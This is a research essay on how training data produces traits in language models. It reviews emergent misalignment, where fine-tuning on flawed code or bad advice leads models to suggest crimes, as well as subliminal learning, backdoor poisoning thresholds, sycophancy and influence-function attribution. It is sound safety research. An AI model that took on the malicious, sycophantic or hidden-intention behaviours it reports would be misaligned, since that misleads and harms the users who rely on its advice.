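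| Number of documents | No change | No change | No change |
| Share of the whole corpus | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Share among competing documents | No change | Weaker | No change |

The column for unrelated text is the most informative, because a larger corpus normally brings more unrelated text as well as more competing text. If adding weather records weakens the general trait as much as adding firm speakers does, competition isn't the reason, and forgetting is a more likely explanation.

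The researchers should first find a number of documents that produces the trait about half the time, because if the model shows the trait nearly always or almost never, dilution could have an effect without changing the score. They would also need several runs of each version, since differences as large as those between Baines and colleagues' control models could easily hide a modest effect of dilution.

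## How can a few examples change a broad disposition?

In the experiments with the fairness charter, 164 contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, which suggests that a few hundred examples can change a disposition a model absorbed from millions of documents. Those examples concerned the same choice as the test, but in other experiments, a small dataset on one subject has changed how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

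### Flawed code and bad advice

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on flawed code that the prompt described as educational.

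Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. When they asked a model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice how to make money quickly, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

How often this happens varies with the model and the subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time. When fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, they did so at most 0.4% of the time.

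### How many bad examples does it take?

A few hundred examples can be enough to change a broad disposition. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, had roughly the same effect, but using 1%, or 59, had little.

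The smallest dataset also gave the model only about four training steps. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the 59 most influential ones produced most of the full effect, while the 59 least influential had almost no effect. The number of exposures therefore matters here too, but some examples have much more effect per exposure than others. With 5% of the data, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which examples they chose. A classifier's rating of how harmful each example looked explained only part of this difference, and the most influential examples varied between models.

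Good examples can counteract bad ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar test with 6,000 recipes, in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe.

| Study | Bad examples | Good examples | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
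| Paulo and colleagues | About 300 (career advice) | None | About as many as with 5,900 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,500 (health advice) | 4,500 | Some |
| Wang and colleagues | 4,500 (code) | 1,500 | Some |
| *Conditional misalignment* | 600 to 1,800 (fish recipes) | 4,200 to 5,400 | None |

The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ, but 300 bad examples alone had a larger effect on general behavior than 1,800 mixed with safe recipes. We would expect this if a general trait depends on how many examples show it relative to competing ones. Prompts that resembled the training data still produced misaligned answers, and produced more of them as the share of poisonous recipes rose. The safe recipes had apparently limited the trait to prompts with certain cues instead of removing it.

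Unrelated text can also suppress the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each fine-tuning dataset was ordinary chat, and five of six models showed negligible misalignment. The sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

The change is as easy to reverse as to produce. After fine-tuning a model on flawed code, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure code. Misalignment almost disappeared within 140 examples (35 steps of four). Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%.

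### Harmless examples

Harmless data can produce similar shifts. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. For instance, it stated that the United States has 38 states. They called this kind of shift weird generalization, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss the bird example in *The Persona Selection Model*.

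Fine-tuning a model on odd tastes can even make it misaligned, as Anders Woodruff first reported. Li, Dai and colleagues found the same in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) when they fine-tuned models on a dataset that contained no malice, only unpopular preferences such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme case in 2025, called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference, although its training data never mentions owls.

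Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such lists. With a teacher that loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to at most 50.4% under Qwen's default system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation). It reached 97.9% when they trained and tested the student with a system prompt that described it as ChatGPT. The effect largely disappeared when the system prompts in training and testing differed, or when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set.

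Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer with an argument about models that share a starting point. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change, Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on some text changes with each weight, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

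step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The step's overlap with the teacher's own change is then:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Training a student model to match a teacher's outputs never pushes the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Learning to match the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which can also pass on a preference that has nothing to do with numbers. The guarantee doesn't hold if the two models start from different weights.

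Often the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, with no change to the teacher's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts like a direction added to the teacher's activations, much like a persona vector, and that the student learns to reproduce that direction. In support of this, researchers could not induce a love of raccoons or frogs by adding such a direction, and those preferences didn't pass to students either.

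A shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
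|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect isn't always an artifact of adding weights. In another test, they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number appeared. With this change, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

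Counting the documents that express a trait therefore can't explain how a model learns it. A perfect judge would correctly find no documents about owls in the owl-loving model's number lists. Better classifiers can't help, because the effect depends on how the text relates to the model that learns from it. The same numbers can have a strong effect on one model and almost none on another.

Subliminal learning probably explains little of what a model learns from ordinary web pages, because people wrote those pages, not a model with similar weights. It matters more for synthetic text, especially when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related one.

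### Selecting a character instead of building one

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation for how a small dataset could change dispositions learned from many scattered examples. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting novels, speeches and forum threads requires it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each further training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious person in general.

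On this view, training can give a model a disposition either by building the ability to behave that way (acquisition) or by turning a behavior the model can already produce into its default (selection).

Marks and colleagues don't put numbers on this, but Bayes' rule suggests why selection could take so few examples. Let L be how many times likelier an example is to come from a malicious assistant than from a careful one. Then:

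odds of "malicious" after n examples = starting odds × Lⁿ

Suppose the careful assistant starts out a million times more likely than the malicious character, and L is 3. After 13 examples, the malicious character is more likely. If it had started out a thousand times less likely still, it would take 19 examples, only six more. Real models need more examples, probably because training changes the weights in small steps and because similar examples are not independent evidence. If the starting odds are zero, no number of examples can select the character, and training has to build it.

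The formula also fits the result with educational code. If the user asks for flawed code, a careful assistant would supply it too, so L is about 1 and the odds barely change.

### Evidence that the characters come from pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for representations of characters in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They trained it on pretraining text. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Because the autoencoder had learned this feature from pretraining text, fine-tuning probably amplified a feature the model already had. Persona vectors that form early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant, which also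 suggests that fine-tuning amplifies existing features.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found villains, accounts of domination, and sarcasm on many topics.

However, fine-tuning on those documents did not reproduce the effect. Even after another model had cleaned them up and paired them with prompts, the misalignment rate stayed below 5%, and many answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a model wrote using the documents as inspiration gave a rate of 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may link an existing persona to the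 assistant's role, which a web page about a villain doesn't do. If so, a model can learn a persona from one kind of text and learn to adopt it as the assistant from another. But the study doesn't show that the web documents that activate the features also created them.

If the characters come from pretraining, a model without post-training should associate them with the same faint habits. Amram (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram had a post-trained model write number lists, sometimes with a prompt that it loved owls and sometimes that it loved trains. The pretrained model scored how probable the lists were after a description of an owl-loving or a train-loving assistant. With batches of 30 lists, these scores ranked an owl lover's batch as more owl-like than a train lover's 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When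 asked directly which prompt had produced the lists, the post-trained model was right 61% of the time.

The method also worked on ordinary advice from a model prompted to secretly want to harm the user. It told batches of this advice from a normal model's 94% of the time, and a pretrained model from another family did so 82% of the time. This is good evidence that pretraining links characters to very subtle patterns in text. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, since students trained on the owl lover's numbers did not come to prefer owls.

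The best evidence comes from experiments by Minder and colleagues, who varied whether the pretraining data included moral reflections. Identical post-training then brought out different values depending on that data. But the post-training used 300,000 conversations, so the experiments don't show that a few examples could have done the same.

### Rival accounts

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Two results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects caused almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as one that had, even though it had less safety training to lose.

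Li and colleagues propose a more serious alternative, that the bad behaviour simply spreads to questions similar to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the model's activations. Questions further away tended to get less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When a prompt told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a generally evil persona.

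The contrast is less clear than those averages suggest. With the evil prompt, the correlations for the four models tested ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and OLMo's was almost the same as after fine-tuning. The correlations also use averages over groups of questions and come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they overstate how predictable a single answer is.

The format of the training data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and flawed code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by about half on average in the versions written as code. They also found that the direction in OLMo's activations associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was unrelated to the one after training on flawed code. These results count against the simplest version of persona selection, in which the model adopts one villainous persona in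 every context. A version in which the model selects different personas in different contexts could explain these results and the poisonous fish recipes, but it predicts much less because it is so flexible.

Persona selection also has trouble explaining subliminal learning, because transfer is usually far weaker between different models. If the numbers were evidence of an owl lover's character, as flawed code may be evidence of malice, any capable model should learn the preference from them. Amram's results suggest that models share part of the signal, but much of the effect seems to come from quirks of a particular network.

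A direct test of persona selection would remove text about malicious characters from pretraining and then fine-tune the model on flawed code. If it became as broadly misaligned as a model pretrained on the unfiltered text, that would count against persona selection, because fine-tuning could hardly have selected a villain learned from the removed text. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources for this experiment. A less demanding one would look for a consistent character that a few training examples produce but no prompt can elicit from the pretrained model.

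Such tests need predictions made in advance, because a suitable character is easy to think of afterwards. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then corrected itself, which people don't usually do. They attribute this to the model's failed attempt to portray a coherent assistant. They may be right, but if any strange behaviour can count as a badly played character, no observation could refute the theory. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

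### What follows about a trait's origin

If fine-tuning selects a trait, the number of examples it takes is almost no guide to how much pretraining text built the trait. In the calculation above, a character a thousand times rarer needed only six more examples. Small-data effects are therefore consistent with diffuse learning, but they don't favor it over learning from a concentrated source. A character built from a few thousand concentrated documents might be as easy to select as one built from millions of scattered ones.

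Even if a few examples are enough to produce a trait, it may not have come from pretraining. In the experiments with trading crews, 164 examples had much of the same effect as the charter documents on a model that had never seen those documents. Small datasets can teach new behaviour, at least when the test closely resembles the examples. A pretraining origin is more likely when the behaviour extends well beyond the examples and the pretrained model already represents it.

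Fine-tuning a finished model on the documents suspected of producing a trait is also a poor way to test whether they did. Text about villains may have helped create the character that training on bad advice later brings out, yet fine-tuning the finished assistant on that text may have little effect.

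## What do the learning curves imply for finding a trait's sources?

The most direct way to test whether a document is a source of a trait is to retrain the model without it and see whether the trait weakens. The learning curve for facts gives a rough estimate of how much the trait should weaken. If many documents express the trait, the estimated change is far too small to measure.

### The effect of one document

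On the rough line for BLOOM-176B, accuracy is a + b log₁₀(n), where n is the number of relevant documents and b is about 10 points. Adding one document therefore changes accuracy by:

b log10(n + 1) − b log10(n) = b log10((n + 1) / n)

Once n is large, this is close to 4.3/n points. Removing k documents changes accuracy by:

b log10((n − k) / n)

| Relevant documents (n) | Add one | Remove 100 | Remove 90% |
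|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.41 points | – | −10 points |
| 1,000 | +0.004 | −0.46 | −10 |
| 10,000 | +0.0004 | −0.04 | −10 |
| 100,000 | +0.00004 | −0.004 | −10 |

The loss depends on the fraction of documents removed, so removing the same 100 documents has about 100 times less effect when there are 100,000 than when there are 1,000.

Even a drop in accuracy of half a percentage point is hard to detect. If two models each get about half of their test questions right, it would take about 95,000 questions to distinguish a 0.46-point drop from random variation, and about a billion for a drop of 0.004 points.

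Differences between training runs are a bigger obstacle. Baines and colleagues trained four 12-billion-parameter control models without any charter documents, and the models' scores had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If runs usually vary that much, comparing two runs can detect only drops of more than about 13 points. On the line for facts, a drop that large corresponds to removing 95% of the relevant documents.

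All of this assumes that dispositions follow the same curve as facts. The slope may well differ, since the charter motive grew by about 28 points per tenfold increase in documents in the same 12-billion-parameter model. But even with that slope, removing 100 of 100,000 documents would still lower the motive by only about 0.01 points, and a 13-point drop would require removing two thirds of the documents.

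### If the curve has a threshold or a plateau

For finding a trait's sources, the shape of the learning curve matters more than its slope. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could teach a response to a trigger phrase and 100 could not. Removing one of the 250 would presumably change nothing, so no single document is responsible for the response, but removing 150 would eliminate it. On a curve like this, removing 100 documents could have no effect or eliminate the response entirely, depending on how far the total was above the threshold.

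Even large deletions have little effect when the learning curve is on a plateau. The experiments on bad career advice suggest a plateau, since 5% of the examples had about the same effect as all of them. If the effect had instead grown by 10 points with each tenfold increase in data, cutting the data to 5% would have reduced the effect by 13 points. As expected, Paulo and colleagues found that removing a random 20% of the data barely changed the 45% misalignment rate.

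The rate fell to about 40% when they removed the most influential 20% of examples and rose to almost 55% when they removed the least influential 20%. They trained 12 models for each test, so they could detect differences of this size. The rise is a problem for any curve based on the number of examples, because the removed examples were all harmful advice, yet the trait became stronger without them.

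Documents may have helped teach a trait even if deleting them has no effect, because many other documents could each have taught it too.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. Researchers therefore estimate each document's effect with influence functions, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues did for grammatical patterns:

influence of document z on behaviour f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

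Here ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the document changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇f does the same for a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an answer. H is the curvature of the training loss, and it is so large that researchers have to approximate it.

An influence score estimates the slope of the learning curve at the current number of documents, which can be misleading for a common trait. On the line for facts, each of n documents has a marginal effect of about 4.3/n points, so the effects of all n documents add up to about 4.3 points. But at n = 10,000 accuracy is 55%, and removing every document would eliminate nearly all of it. The sum of the scores would therefore miss most of the documents' combined effect. On a plateau, each score would be close to zero.

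### Facts, procedures and dispositions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual recall with simple mathematics. They used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required calculation, such as finding the slope of a line.

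For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the calculations, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents containing answers to individual steps, but these documents did not rank in the top 500.

The documents that did rank highly often showed how to do the calculation. Code or mathematics for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions relied on separate sets of documents.

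These results only partly support the common interpretation that models rely on more documents when they reason. Individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on recalling facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need many documents to memorize a fact. They ranked only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents with a large influence on reasoning.

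Like a procedure, a disposition is a way of responding that can appear in replies with little else in common, such as flattery about a poem and flattery about a tax return. If sycophancy works like finding a slope, documents that influence one of these replies should also influence the other. But Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation in documents' influence between different kinds of calculation, and poems and tax returns may be as different to a model as slopes and arithmetic. Computing this correlation for varied sycophantic replies would be a good first test of whether there is a single disposition to trace.

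Tracing a disposition from one reply is also difficult because the reply can include unrelated content. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fine-tuned model that advised a user to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Standard influence functions returned training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they replaced f with activation along a direction for evil, similar to a persona vector, the method returned examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

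Removing the top examples in these rankings and retraining lowered the models' scores for evil and sycophancy more reliably than removing examples ranked by standard influence functions. But half of each dataset consisted of deliberately bad examples, so the traits had a concentrated source. Different methods can also identify different examples as important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

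### Testing whole categories

A rare fact is fairly easy to trace. If ten documents are relevant to it, an investigator can find them, delete them and retrain the model. This works only if the model could recall the fact before the deletion, which was seldom true of the rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' retraining test.

For a common trait, only removing or adding a whole category is likely to have a visible effect. Removing is usually more practical than adding. If 100,000 documents express a trait, a 10-point drop requires removing 90,000 and a 10-point rise requires adding 900,000.

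But removal has to be nearly complete. On the line for facts, a filter that catches 99% of the 100,000 documents leaves 1,000, and accuracy falls only from 65% to 45%. A trait could therefore survive a very good filter even if the documents were its only source.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, compared removing individual training examples with removing whole groups. It examined why preference training made OLMo 2 more willing to fulfil harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers ranked 378,000 pairs of better and worse answers by how closely the difference between the two answers, measured in the model's activations, matched this change.

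| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the better and worse answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

The group test worked best, but it probably removed more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, four of them would account for about 76,000 pairs. With the group test, an investigator only has to compare 20 sources instead of correctly ranking 378,000 examples.

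Pretraining data has no such list of sources. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues made one by sorting web documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data into 576 combinations of topic and format, such as forum questions about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each combination and averaged their influence scores, because individual scores were too noisy to interpret. If the errors are independent, averaging over 10,000 documents reduces the noise by a factor of 100.

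The categories that helped most with questions about social situations differed greatly from those that helped with science. To test this, the researchers made the model forget high-influence documents and, separately, random documents on the same topics. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), a later account of the study, reports that forgetting the high-influence documents lowered the score on the social questions by 1.6 points more than forgetting the random ones. On the other three tests the difference was close to zero, and on one of them forgetting the random documents hurt slightly more.

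This is moderate evidence that the method can find relevant parts of a corpus. However, it ranks categories by average influence per document. The largest category is over 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a small category with a high average may contribute very little in total.

### Comparing stages of training

An investigator can also compare saved versions of a model from each stage without retraining. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) does this for sycophancy in three open models. The table averages the paper's figures across the models.

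| Test | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when a user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with a user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging a user who asks for advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophancy in these models comes from pretraining and example answers. Researchers often blame preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, but it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

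The results are good evidence about when sycophancy appeared in these models, but weaker evidence about what each stage could produce. One model already agreed with users 92% of the time before preference training, so it had little room to become more agreeable. If sycophancy levels off, whichever stage comes first will seem responsible for it. A fairer test would give preference training to a model trained on example answers that contained no sycophancy.

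The results for pretrained models are also hard to interpret. A model that abandons a correct answer may be continuing the conversation plausibly, or may just give unstable answers, and neither is quite the same as an assistant's habit of pleasing people.

### Predicting a change in values from the data

If many documents each contribute a little to a trait, the average of a dataset may be more informative than its most influential example. Sun, Conmy and Engels tested this idea on Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026). They first used prompts that put two values in conflict to measure the priority the model gave to 265 values at each stage of training. The priority of safety-related values rose when the model trained on example answers and fell during preference training.

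They then tried to predict the second change from the preference data alone. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the model's activations on the worse answer from those on the better one. They averaged these differences and measured how far the average pointed in the direction of each value. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual ones. A random 1% of the data gave much the same predictions, as we would expect if the values are spread throughout the dataset.

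Even so, the researchers call their prediction results somewhat inconclusive. Most of the change came from Olmo refusing fewer requests, and many of the 265 values rise or fall with refusal, so the method may have predicted one simple change instead of many separate ones. It also failed on some other datasets. In one, the better answers were safer than the worse ones but less safe than what Olmo would have written, so training made the model less safe although the method had predicted it would become safer. The researchers suspect that their approximations are too simple.

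The learning curves also show a limit of ranking documents. Every ranking has a top document, even if removing it would change nothing. Olmo's preference data included some pairs that favoured going along with a user's delusions and others that favoured refusing, and a ranking doesn't explain why the first kind prevailed.

Goodfire's parallel work on the same family of models traced some changes to individual training examples. According to Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, one of these changes was a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Few examples are likely to affect such a specific behavior, so it resembles a rare fact more than a general change in values.

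### A few documents about assistants

The main objection to treating common traits as diffuse is that these calculations may count the wrong documents. A model may learn what flattery is from the whole corpus, but learn from a few chat transcripts and articles about chatbots that assistants flatter. Flattery would then be common in the corpus, but the assistant's tendency to flatter would depend on a small set of documents that a search could find. Tice and colleagues' results from filtering out text about AI give this some support, but the filter removed far more than examples of bad behaviour.

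Deletion could separate the two explanations. Suppose that a million pretraining documents show sycophancy, and 10,000 of them involve assistants. With a slope of 10 points, the explanations predict very different results:

| Documents removed | If all speakers count equally | If only assistants count |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 involving assistants | −0.04 points | Most or all of the trait disappears |
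| 10,000 involving other speakers | −0.04 points | No change |
| 990,000 involving other speakers | −20 points | No change |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because both removals take out the same number of documents. A large drop in flattery in the first row alone would show that a few documents about assistants matter much more than their number suggests. If the first and third removals both weakened the trait, the model might be learning how to flatter from the other speakers and learning to do it by default from the documents about assistants. Researchers could check this by asking each model to play a flatterer. A model that plays one well but doesn't flatter by default has kept the ability.

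The researchers should replace the deleted documents with similar text that contains no sycophancy. Otherwise, the first model would also be trained on less text about assistants in general, which could itself change the model's behaviour. All the models would need the same post-training, without sycophantic answers, since a few hundred examples could restore the trait. The researchers should also test the models before post-training, in case post-training hides the difference between them.

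Even then, researchers would need about ten runs of each version to detect a 4-point drop, if runs vary as much as Baines and colleagues' did. The corpus should also contain little text written by closely related models, because subliminal learning could pass on the trait through documents that no search for sycophancy would find.
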